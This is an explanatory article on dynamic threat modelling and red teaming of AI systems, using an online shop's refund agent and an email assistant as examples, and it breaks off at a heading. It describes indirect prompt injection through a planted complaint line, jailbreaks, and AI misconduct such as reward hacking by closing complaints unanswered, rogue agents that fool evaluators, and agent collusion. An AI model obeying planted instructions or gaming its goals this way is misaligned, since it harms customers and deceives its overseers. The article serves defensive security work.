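# Dynamic threat modelling of AI systems and how it works with red teaming

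## What threat modelling and red teaming are

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system, who or what would cause it, by what steps, and which measures should stop it. The written result is called a threat model. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out whether an attacker could make it fail or cause harm. Security engineers developed threat modelling for ordinary software, and red teaming goes back to military exercises. AI developers now use both with some adjustments, because an AI system can change from month to month, takes instructions in plain language, and can do damage even when nobody has attacked it.

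### The basic terms

Suppose a small company runs an online shop. A customer's browser sends a name, an address and a card number to the shop's web server, which stores them in a database. A thief on the same café wi-fi network as the customer might read the data on its way to the server.

| Term | Meaning | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Anything whose loss, exposure or corruption would count as harm | The customers' card numbers and addresses |
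| Threat actor | Whoever or whatever could cause the harm, described by goals, skill, resources and access | The thief, who wants money, has free software and shares the network |
| Threat | Something that could happen and would harm an asset | The thief reads card numbers in transit |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that lets the threat succeed | The connection has no encryption |
| Trust boundary | A point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust | The point where traffic from the open internet enters the server |
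| Mitigation | A measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful | Encrypting the connection |
| Risk | How likely the harm is, taken together with how bad it would be | High without encryption, since the attack is cheap and card numbers sell |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once mitigations are in place | Someone could still break into the database |

Newcomers most often confuse threats with vulnerabilities. Encryption removes the vulnerability in the shop's connection but not the threat, because the thief in the café still wants card numbers and will look for another way to get them.

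Official definitions are similar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as quoted in O'Reilly's *Risk Centric Threat Modeling*, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could adversely affect an agency's operations. A US government glossary, ASPR's *Appendix B*, defines an asset as "anything that has value to an organization". Under NIST's definition of *risk assessment*, the assessor analyses threats and vulnerabilities and considers the mitigations already in place or planned.

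NIST's definition of an adversary is too narrow for AI because it covers only individuals, groups, organisations and governments (*Appendix C Glossary of Terms*). *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, points out that a machine learning model can be an asset, a control or a threat actor. For example, a competitor might steal a shop's model, the shop might rely on it to screen out fraudulent orders, or the model might itself do the harm. So "threat actor" has to cover the model as well as people.

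### The four questions

Threat modelling has many competing methods, but most answer the same four questions. Adam Shostack, a security engineer who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, first set them out in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to Tufts University. In 2020 he and fourteen other practitioners and researchers adopted them in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of the field's values and principles.

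1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the system. Course notes from the University of Wisconsin list what to identify: the users, the active components, the data and the trust boundaries. For the shop, that means customers, staff, the browser, the server, the database and perhaps a courier firm that receives addresses.
2. "What can go wrong?" The team goes through the description and looks for threats. The thief in the café is one; a courier's employee who copies the address list is another.
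3. "What are we going to do about it?" For each threat the team chooses a mitigation or accepts the risk. Against threats that expose data, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) recommends access control policies or encryption.
4. "Did we do a good enough job?" The team checks that the mitigations work and that the list has no obvious gaps. The shop might find that it encrypted the payment page and forgot the page where customers change their address.

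Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words the last question as "Did we do a good job?", without the Manifesto's "enough". The question seems better with "enough", because every working system has some residual risk and someone has to decide how much is tolerable.

The second and fourth questions are harder to answer when the system contains AI. Ordinary software follows known code paths, so an engineer can trace what a given input will do. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* explains that generative AI systems are probabilistic and can treat natural language as instructions to execute, which makes data and commands harder to tell apart. In the original shop, a customer's email was only data, but an AI model that reads the email may follow a sentence in it as a command.

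### From attack trees and STRIDE to the Manifesto

Two publications from 1999 shaped threat modelling as software engineers know it. One, *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, April 1999), presented STRIDE, which sorts security threats into six categories, and recommended that every Microsoft product team use it during design. It appeared in an internal Microsoft journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

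The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described attack trees in a programmers' magazine in December 1999. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and, below it, the steps that reach it, either as alternatives or in combination. Edward Amoroso had described very similar "threat trees" in a 1994 textbook. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) also complained that the word "security" has no meaning until one asks "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" The first question leads to threat actors, and the second is the reason for revising a threat model.

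*Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports that Microsoft had documented threat modelling methods from 1999 and later built them into its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of processes for all products with significant security or privacy risks. In most firms, threat modelling was a workshop in which engineers mapped the architecture, listed threats and wrote down mitigations. Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling Is Now Even More Critical for AI-Native Applications* (2025) describes this format and calls it a poor match for AI. In Microsoft's 2012 article, a consultant who had spent about nine months building threat models with customers reports finding insecure design in every engagement. This is one person's experience, and it does not show how much the workshops missed.

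### From war games to language models

The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. In the early 19th century the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s.

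The idea entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess the security of classified systems. In the 1990s, companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. After the attacks of September 2001, the practice spread through American government agencies. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the exercises also expanded from technical break-ins to include physical entry and deception of staff.

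*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described red teaming as a practice in which a team of security experts or insiders plans and carries out attacks on its own organisation, within limits that prevent lasting damage. Sometimes a blue team responds. The paper recommended red teaming for AI too, and said that systematic stress-testing of real-world AI systems "has only just begun". Less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft alone had red-teamed more than 100 such products by January 2025.

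Red teaming has grown without agreement on what it is. Majumdar and colleagues give a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation, but argue that this is too narrow. They think red teaming should question a project's assumptions from the moment someone proposes it, including whether the problem needs AI at all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on the model, neglect the system around it, and seldom work from a realistic threat model. The first criticism calls for broader critical thinking and the second for the discipline of cyber security, but both apply to testers who type hostile prompts at a model without asking who would do so in practice, or why.

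### Three kinds of threat

Suppose the online shop now installs an agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools. The agent reads complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds. It can be involved in harm in three ways.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) defines *direct prompt injection* as an attack in which the attacker controls the user's request and puts malicious instructions there. In *indirect prompt injection*, the user's request is innocent, but the attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, email or document. For example, an employee asks the agent to summarise the day's complaints, and one complaint contains a line telling the agent to send a refund to the writer's card. The attacker needs to control only one input channel and doesn't need access to the model's internals or the shop's software.

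People may also misuse the system. A dishonest employee could ask the agent to write convincing letters that trick customers out of their passwords. The agent would harm other people by doing what its user wants, without anyone having broken into anything.

Lastly, the model itself may cause harm that nobody intended. For example, the manager tells the agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and it closes them unanswered. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its developers or owners measure success. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses reward hacking as the representative case of "rogue agents", which depart from intended behaviour while appearing legitimate to evaluators and users. Agents can also cause harm in more mundane ways. Infosecurity Magazine reports that security professionals worry about agents with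 excessive permissions deleting users' files on their own initiative.

Attacks on the system are security risks, while misuse and harmful conduct are safety risks. The same people increasingly handle both. Microsoft's red team looks for both together, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers them in one taxonomy.

These categories can overlap. A customer who types a malicious instruction into the shop's chat window is both misusing the system as a user and attacking it through direct prompt injection. It can also be hard to tell from outside whether an agent that sent money to the wrong account followed a planted instruction or went wrong by itself. The distinction still matters because the mitigations differ. Filtering hostile text out of incoming email would help against the fraudulent complaint, but not against the dishonest employee, whose request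 arrives through the proper channel, or the manager's badly chosen target.

### What "dynamic" adds

A threat model describes a system as its writers understood it at one point in time. *Threats Management Throughout the Software Service Life-Cycle* (2014) pointed out that an online service may look secure enough early on, but that threats, vulnerabilities, probabilities and consequences can all change abruptly. For an AI system, it helps to consider the system, its attackers, its uses and the evidence separately.

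The system can change without its owner doing anything, because most companies rent a model from a provider that releases new versions. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for overseeing agents, points out that ordinary change control will not catch such a release because it is not a change event inside the customer's organisation. Yet the release can invalidate the record of normal behaviour that the customer uses to monitor the agent. The monitor may then raise false alarms or, worse, give a false sense of coverage.

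Attackers learn new techniques and acquire better tools, so *From Firewalls to Frontiers* advises red teams to update their profiles of threat actors frequently. Many existing methods make little provision for such updates. *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a literature review on software-controlled machinery, found models that could accommodate new attack techniques but had no process for continuous updating or validation.

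A change of use can change the risks even when the model and the attackers stay the same. When the shop's agent only answered questions about delivery times, a misleading email could at worst produce a wrong answer, but once the agent issues refunds, the same email can cause it to pay out money. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists expected uses among the considerations that should guide what testers cover, so a new use is a reason to reconsider what they cover.

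Sometimes only the evidence changes, as when a red team finds an attack route that nobody had listed or another company publishes an account of an incident. The danger already existed, but the old threat model now looks wrong. Whole taxonomies can also become outdated quickly. In *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, Cisco explains that it revised its framework nine months after introducing it.

### The term "dynamic threat modelling"

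Dynamic threat modelling does not appear to have a standard definition. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of something, such as an application or a piece of data, and includes no dynamic variant. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists a similar idea, "continuous refinement over a single delivery", among its values, but does not use the term. Practitioners also speak of "continuous" and "living" threat models, but these terms have no fixed meaning either.

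Those who do write "dynamic" mean several different things by it:

- Gruve's *Dynamic Threat Modeling*, a vendor's glossary entry, describes automated tools that reassess a system with every code change and watch it while it runs, though the entry adds that human experts remain necessary.
- NHIMG's *Dynamic Security and Utility Threat Model* concerns a trade-off: how attackers adapt to a control, and how much the control gets in the way of legitimate users.
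- Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2024), in *ACTISM*, update a car's security model as threats and attackers' tactics evolve, with a Tesla infotainment system as their example.
- *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) presents maps of possible attack paths that software redraws as devices join and leave a network.

Practice varies as much as vocabulary. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021) reports interviews with eleven practitioners, eight of whom had some way of keeping threat models up to date. One used a list of changes that triggered a new assessment, another tracked source code changes and reviewed them periodically with the system's architect, and a third modelled only new components and whatever they affected. The paper concludes that there is "no common continuous threat modeling approach". The sample is small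 and the interviews didn't cover language models, but threat modelling for AI is a younger field and is unlikely to have settled on a common approach.

Dynamic threat modelling can be defined as keeping a threat model current by revising it when the system, its attackers, its uses or the evidence change. The definition does not specify how often the revision happens or whether people or software do it. For example, a shop owner who rereads and corrects a two-page threat model each time their AI agent gains a new tool is doing dynamic threat modelling. Scanning code every night does not qualify if the company never reconsiders who might attack it or what its agent can now do.

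## How threat modelling differs from red teaming

A threat model is a set of claims about a system, and a red team tests some of those claims by attacking the system. People confuse the two because the same staff often do both and because each depends on the other. Red teamers need a threat model to know which attackers to imitate, and the model's claims are guesses until someone tests them.

| | Threat modelling | Red teaming |
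|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | What could go wrong, through whom and by which steps? | Can an attacker bring this harm about on this system? |
| What it needs | A description of the system and people who know it | A working target, the owner's permission, and the tools and access of the attacker it imitates |
| What it produces | A list of threats, with a mitigation or an accepted risk for each | Records of attacks that worked, and sometimes a success rate |
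| When it can start | Before anyone has built the system | Once there is something to attack, even a prototype |
| What it covers | Whatever its writers thought of, including attacks too slow, costly or dangerous to try | Whatever the testers had the time, skill and instructions to try |
| How it misleads | The list looks complete, and the mitigations may exist only on paper | A clean result looks like safety |

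A month before the online shop lets its agent issue refunds, the manager and an engineer can use a diagram of the system to write down that a customer might plant an instruction in a complaint, that the agent might obey it, and that a £50 limit on refunds will contain the loss. They don't need a working agent for this, but the last two statements are guesses until someone tests them. The agent might ignore planted instructions. The limit might apply to each refund rather than each customer, which would let a thief collect £50 forty times.

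Once the agent exists, a red team could settle both points in an afternoon. But it would learn nothing about the courier's employee who copies the address list unless someone asked it to investigate that threat.

A threat model can also mislead when every line in it is correct. Engineers tend to examine a system one component at a time, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination. The shop's refund tool and its email reader might each pass inspection but be dangerous when connected.

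### Why a clean result proves little

A successful attack shows that the attack is possible, but a failed one is much harder to interpret. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a bank that hires a red team to break into its vault. If the bank fears cat burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who talks an employee into opening the vault, it gives the team personnel files, and lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. CSET treats a vault that stays locked as evidence that the security works. That seems right for the kind of burglar the team imitated, but the bank has learned very little about the other kind.

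Imitating a strong attacker takes a lot of resources. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes separate red-team specifications for different tiers of attacker, from persistent non-state groups up to well-funded states. For the top tier, testers would receive insider credentials, physical access to buildings, full knowledge of the system's internals and the kind of network access that a previously unknown software flaw would give. A developer that worries about foreign intelligence services but gives its red team only a chat window learns almost nothing about that threat if the team finds no problems.

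Chance matters too, because a language model may respond differently to the same input. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, advises testers to retry each attack several times and log the conditions under which it worked. Suppose a planted instruction fools the shop's agent one time in a hundred. If the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is about 37% (0.99^100). Testers would need roughly 300 tries to bring that down to 5%, and those tries would cover only one wording of one attack.

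The instructions that organisers give testers also affect what the testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, such as length and whether they defined harm. For an experiment, they then had a language model rewrite five real instruction sheets, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. The model rewrote each sheet for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them against five target models, making 22,500 attacks, and another AI model judged the responses.

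Across all targets, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% at the intermediate level and 17.3% at the most specific. Some individual results varied more. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, the rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% under the broad instruction to 5.3% when the instruction named a specific harm, such as directions for making the poison ricin. Two teams testing the same model for physical harm could therefore have reached very different conclusions, depending on how specific their instructions were. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model.

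Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". They found similar patterns when they repeated the work with a frontier model as attacker and as target. However, every attacker was software, and a single AI judge scored the results. How strongly instructions steer human testers remains unknown.

### What a success rate measures

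Many red teams report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that met the stated criterion for success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare such rates when they shouldn't. They treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts:

- *s*, the criterion that decides whether a response counts as a success;
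- *D*, the distribution of harmful goals from which the attacker's requests come;
- *C*, the conditions, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

Suppose one jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. The first did better in those tests, but calling it the better technique also requires showing that *s*, *D* and *C* were comparable and that the judge scoring the responses applied *s* accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatched comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

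At the shop, one tester could easily count a success whenever the agent promises a refund, while another counts one only when money leaves the account. Their percentages would then measure different things. If a red team reports a success rate without a written threat model, readers can't tell which outcome it counted.

### Five hard cases

When an activity seems to fall between threat modelling and red teaming, it helps to ask whether anyone attacked a working system and whether they imitated a particular kind of threat actor.

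In a *tabletop exercise*, people talk through an attack, with some of them playing the attacker, as in *Kriegsspiel*. Security analysts still use the format. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026) applies wargaming to a systems-theoretic security analysis of AI-enabled systems. Nobody interacts with the system during the exercise, so it doesn't test any claim about what the software would do. In that respect, it is threat modelling with role play. But it can test the people and reveal real weaknesses, for example that nobody on the shop's staff knows how to switch off the agent at a weekend.

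A *penetration test*, like red teaming, attacks a working system, but usually a smaller part of it. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) arranges offensive testing by depth. A vulnerability assessment looks for known weaknesses without exploiting them. A penetration test exploits weaknesses in agreed components, often on a copy of the system. A full red team pursues an objective such as stealing a model, often covertly, by any route a real attacker might use within legal and ethical limits. For example, an assessment might note that a model's interface has no limit on queries. A penetration tester would then send enough queries to build a working replica of the model, while a full red team might instead trick an employee into handing over a password.

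That makes it a narrow form of red teaming, though the terms have not always been used that way. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites earlier writers on computer security for whom red teaming meant modelling an adversary and mapping vulnerabilities, while penetration testers carried out the attacks. Most engineers would now call something close to that earlier red teaming "threat modelling".

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* measures whether a model could give serious help with something like making a weapon or breaking into a network. Evaluators may set the model difficult tasks without anyone playing an attacker. They want to know whether the answers behind the model's refusals would be useful, while red teamers want to know whether a user can get past those refusals. Some exercises mix the two. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that expert testers sometimes received models without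 safety guardrails, and that some early work called red teaming looked more like open-ended exploration of what the model could do. A capability result is best treated as evidence for the threat model, because it helps establish what a threat actor would gain from the system.

An *automated prompt scan* sends many prepared attacks to a model and scores the replies. The scan attacks a working system, but it uses the threat model of whoever wrote the tool. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly. Nvidia's Garak, for instance, comes with a fixed set of tests centred on prompt injection. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, instead requires teams to supply their own test data and code. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI security, describes existing tools as suited to finding vulnerabilities within each tool's own scope.

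A scan that tries to make an office assistant email out confidential files reveals little about whether the same assistant might delete the company's servers on its own. The scan's scores may also be unreliable. More than half of the tools that CSET examined used an AI model as judge, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the scores were. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* adds that automation cannot help users decide which failures to test for. A scan seems useful as a cheap first check, or for repeating known attacks after a change. A company would be unwise to describe its agent as red-teamed just because it had run a scan.

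In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders for flaws they report. This counts as red teaming because the attacks are real and the company has permitted them, but nobody assigns the participants a threat actor. They choose their own targets and have reason to prefer whatever earns money quickly. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes a similar problem in a time-limited exercise, where testers kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. If a bounty programme receives no reports about the refund tool, the company usually can't tell whether the tool is sound or nobody tried to attack it.

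### What 99 AI papers and 69 cyber papers reported

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, by Anusha Sinha and colleagues (September 2025), has the best available comparison of AI and cyber red teams. It sorts 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming by which stages of an engagement each one mentions. The papers come from an earlier review by several of the same researchers.

All of the AI papers described exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. Not one of the 99 AI papers reported any of these four stages:

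- *Pre-engagement*, in which the red team and the system's owner agree on scope, rules and a threat model. The shop might permit attacks on the agent but forbid testers to refund real money.
- *Scanning*, in which the team surveys the target to see what it can reach.
- *Vulnerability analysis*, in which it works out which weaknesses an attacker could use.
- *Cyber exploitation*, in which it breaks into the conventional software around the model.

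One would expect a threat model to contribute mainly to the first and third of these. Their absence fits the paper's wider criticism that threat models are missing.

However, the review counts what people wrote in papers, which may differ from what red teams do. A researcher who jailbreaks a public chatbot has no client to agree rules with, and companies that do agree rules may have no reason to publish them. The figures are therefore good evidence that the two research communities work separately, but weaker evidence about commercial red teams. The zero on the cyber side should also be read cautiously, because many of the systems in those 69 papers may not have contained any AI to attack.

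Sinha and colleagues also criticise jailbreak research for ignoring easier routes to the same end. A researcher may report a clever way to extract dangerous instructions from a model without checking whether a web search would turn them up. They make three recommendations on threat modelling:

1. Define an explicit threat model, as specifically as possible, and keep closely to it.
2. Build profiles of threat actors from threat intelligence and from the system's own records, and update them frequently.
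3. Aim at the vulnerabilities with the highest risk, weighing the size of the harm against the likelihood that someone will exploit the weakness.

The second recommendation makes the threat model dynamic. The third is sensible but hard to follow fully, because it requires quantified risks. Most organisations will lack good figures for how often attackers try a new technique on a new kind of agent, so they may only be able to rank the risks roughly.

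A drawback of the first recommendation is that testers who keep closely to a specific threat model may miss harms outside it. In the later experiment on instructions, some of the most specific instructions also led to fewer successful attacks. Vague instructions can cause problems too, as when testers kept returning to the easy risk area. Sinha and colleagues allow speculative threat models, especially in research on new attack techniques. An owner could also reserve part of a red team's time for unscripted attacks and report those results separately.

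### The dispute over what AI red teaming should include

The lack of an agreed definition of red teaming is mainly a problem in AI, since CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes cyber red teaming as relatively mature and well understood. The disagreement affects threat modelling because each view of what a red team should do implies a different list of threats.

#### A branch of cyber red teaming

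Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a speciality within cyber red teaming and to use its threat modelling. Their main argument is that real attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through the model or a badly configured database, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, fails to imitate them. They also argue that this arrangement would be convenient, because cyber security already has rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing flaws and well-maintained tools, and has previously expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

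Van Tuyl, who runs services at the security firm SpecterOps, supports this from his own work. Most of his firm's clients build applications around someone else's model and connect them to email, customer records and cloud services. He reports finding mostly long-known security mistakes, such as excessive permissions. In the Salesloft Drift incident, his example, attackers obtained credentials connected with a chatbot and used them to reach other systems, which required no AI-specific technique. Van Tuyl sells this kind of testing and gives no counts, so his account shows that such failures are common in his work, but it doesn't establish what share of all AI risk they make up.

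This position is weakest on safety. Cyber red teams traditionally look for harm to the organisation that owns the system, usually from an intruder. When a chatbot worsens a user's depression, there is no intruder, and the person harmed is a customer. Sinha and colleagues accept that these risks go beyond ordinary cyber security, and propose bringing in specialists such as psychologists, chemists and virologists. For models that act against their developers' intentions, they suggest borrowing from the study of insider threats, meaning harm by trusted employees. That might work, but a team that includes psychologists and virologists and treats models as possible insider threats is already quite different from the cyber red teams it was supposed to be based on.

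#### A different kind of practice

Others think AI differs so much from ordinary software that it needs a practice of its own. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*, an article by a vendor, points out that the standard databases of software flaws do not capture prompt injection, that a model's behaviour can change as a conversation proceeds, and that safety failures can occur without any error in the code. It also argues that testers need to know some linguistics, psychology and data science. People who hold this view have proposed separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules.

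An engineer can fix many software flaws with a small change to the code, while researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress on preventing them. But cyber security has permanent flaws too. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet, which is insecure and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by adding layers of protection and making attacks harder to carry out. Van Tuyl agrees that prompt injection and unpredictable responses are new, but he compares prompt injection to social engineering, the manipulation of employees, which cyber red teams have practised for years.

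Treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming seems to make more sense for attacks on the system, because a thief who wants a shop's money may combine a planted instruction with a stolen password. It is better treated as a separate practice when the concern is misuse or harmful conduct, since knowing how to scan a network does little to help a tester find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

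#### The whole social and technical system

Majumdar and colleagues call for a wider kind of red teaming, with a "micro" level that covers the model and a "macro" level that covers seven stages in a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the design stage, a red team might ask how users will come to rely too much on the system. At retirement, it might ask what happens to stored personal data and whether users will understand the replacement. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly criticises current practice for covering a narrow range of risks, such as those that are easy to measure or already publicly controversial.

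This proposal nearly erases the distinction between red teaming and threat modelling. At the start of a project there is nothing to attack, so a red team can only ask what might go wrong, which is the second of threat modelling's four questions. A company could then hold a meeting to criticise its plans for a new product and claim to have red-teamed it, and customers would have no way of knowing that nobody had attacked the product.

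Majumdar and colleagues could fairly answer that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and that the narrow meaning came later. They also recommend keeping the levels connected, so that what a team learns about the organisation and its users sets priorities for testing the model, and a flaw in the model prompts a fresh look at the wider risks. This describes well how a threat model and a red team should work together, whatever the two parts are called. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that the plan needs tools that don't yet exist and cooperation across departments, and that it assumes lessons from cyber security will transfer to AI, which may not be true.

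#### "Security theater"

The harshest criticism comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (January 2024), by Michael Feffer and colleagues. The paper examined six exercises on early systems, including GPT-4, Bing Chat, two versions of Claude and the models tested at DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only three produced public examples of harmful outputs, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developers had fixed the problems. The paper also identifies a conflict of interest, because a company's own red team will probably never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team that might do so usually lacks the power to enforce it.

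Feffer and colleagues object to offering red teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern, but they accept that companies may do effective work privately. Their argument is therefore narrower than the claim it is often shortened to, that "red teaming is security theater", meaning a show that reassures people without protecting them. The six exercises they studied, chosen because public reports existed, could not support much more than the narrower argument, and they do not cover later releases.

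The best reply is that in all six of these cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A release also does not prove that the developer ignored the findings, since fixing a flaw and then releasing the model may be the right response. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer fixed the flaw or merely announced a red-teaming exercise. To address this, the paper proposes a list of questions for organisers to answer, starting before the exercise with which threat model it will probe and what level of risk is acceptable. If the shop had written down in advance that it would not launch the refund tool while a planted instruction could move money, its staff would find it harder to explain away a successful attack.

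Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari all worked on this paper, the comparison of 99 and 69 papers, and the experiment with instructions. The three works support one another, but they should not count as independent assessments of the field.

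## Building the first threat model

A team can write a first threat model in eight steps. It draws a diagram of the system, lists the assets, describes the threat actors, lists the threats, estimates likelihood and harm, ranks the threats, chooses mitigations, and records its assumptions with an owner and a date.

Suppose a company's sales staff use an email assistant. The assistant reads each incoming email, searches the company's shared documents for anything relevant and drafts a reply. It can't send emails, so an employee reads each draft and decides whether to send it. One of the shared documents is a confidential contract with a large customer, and an outsider wants to read it. The company and any numbers given for it are illustrative.

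### Drawing the system

The usual drawing for a threat model is a data flow diagram, with boxes for people, programs and data stores, and arrows for the data moving between them. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent as a model that plans and acts in a loop, with tools, a short-term memory, outside services and a long-term data store. Each of these parts should have its own box, because an attacker may be able to reach one but not the others.

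The team then marks the trust boundaries. Outside email crosses one when it enters the mailbox. Text crosses another when the company passes it to the firm that hosts the model, and a draft crosses a third when the employee presses "send".

Like the shop's agent, the assistant also has no reliable boundary inside its model between the company's instructions and an outsider's email. It is therefore safer to draw the assistant as something an outsider can partly control, even though it runs on the company's side of the line.

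The diagram should also show what the assistant may do without asking. Lazer and colleagues grade AI systems from level 0, for systems that give a single answer to a single request, to level 4, for systems that plan, act and learn continuously. The email assistant is probably level 2, because it uses tools but follows a fixed routine.

### Assets and threat actors

For each asset, the team asks what would happen if someone read it, altered it or made it unavailable. Security engineers call these losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The assets include the contract and, less obviously, the sales staff's ability to speak for the company, since customers will believe a message that comes from them.

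W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, asks them to state who may be affected as well as what can go wrong. Stating who may be affected would lead the company to notice that the customer in the contract would also suffer if a competitor saw the prices.

The hard part of describing threat actors is being realistic about their access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) describe attackers by their knowledge, capabilities and goal. They compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks on machine learning with survey answers from 271 people who worked on AI systems. All six attacks were relevant in practice, but researchers had often assumed that attackers had unrealistic access, such as control over a large share of the training data or a very large number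 of queries. The survey did not recruit people who only worked with products like ChatGPT, so its findings may not carry over to an email assistant, but the question of what access an attacker would really have still applies.

The outsider in the example can send as many emails as they like and can read any reply an employee sends. They can't see unsent drafts or the assistant's instructions. If the assistant is a commercial product, they could buy a copy and practise attacks on it first.

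Two other threat actors belong on the list. A salesperson who is about to join a competitor could ask the assistant to collect every contract it can find. The model itself might include one customer's contract in a reply to another customer, even if no one has attacked it.

### Listing the threats

Teams can use STRIDE to look for threats in the diagram, use attack trees to work backwards from a harm, or check the catalogues below for past incidents elsewhere. Because these methods search in different ways, they miss different threats.

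#### STRIDE

To use STRIDE, the team asks which of six kinds of threat could occur at each box and arrow in the diagram.

| Category | Meaning | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | The outsider writes from an address that resembles a customer's |
| Tampering | Altering data or code | Someone edits a shared document that the assistant searches |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can disprove the denial | An employee blames the assistant for a damaging sentence, and no log shows who wrote it |
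| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone who shouldn't have it | A draft contains the contract |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Thousands of long emails use up the month's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one shouldn't have | The outsider, who may only send email, gets the assistant to search the company's files |

This method is systematic and works on a system nobody has built before, but its categories are broad. In the 2026 Shostack + Friends blog post *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, Shostack suggests that STRIDE may be no better than brainstorming at finding threats specific to language models. He expects a risk analysis of language models by the Berryville Institute, a machine learning security group, to yield more specific threats.

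IriusRisk, which sells threat modelling software, goes further and says that STRIDE and similar methods miss threats such as data poisoning, model extraction, misaligned agents and collusion between agents. The first two seem to fit STRIDE well enough, as tampering and information disclosure, although a team unfamiliar with them might not think of them. Misalignment and collusion are harder to place. STRIDE also has no natural category for an assistant that confidently quotes the wrong price, or for an employee who uses it to write fraudulent letters.

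#### Attack trees

An attack tree for the theft of the contract could show how several minor weaknesses add up to a serious one. But Shostack points out that a tree only records an analysis. The method doesn't prompt the writer to look for other ways of reaching the goal, so teams usually combine trees with a more structured method.

#### MITRE ATLAS

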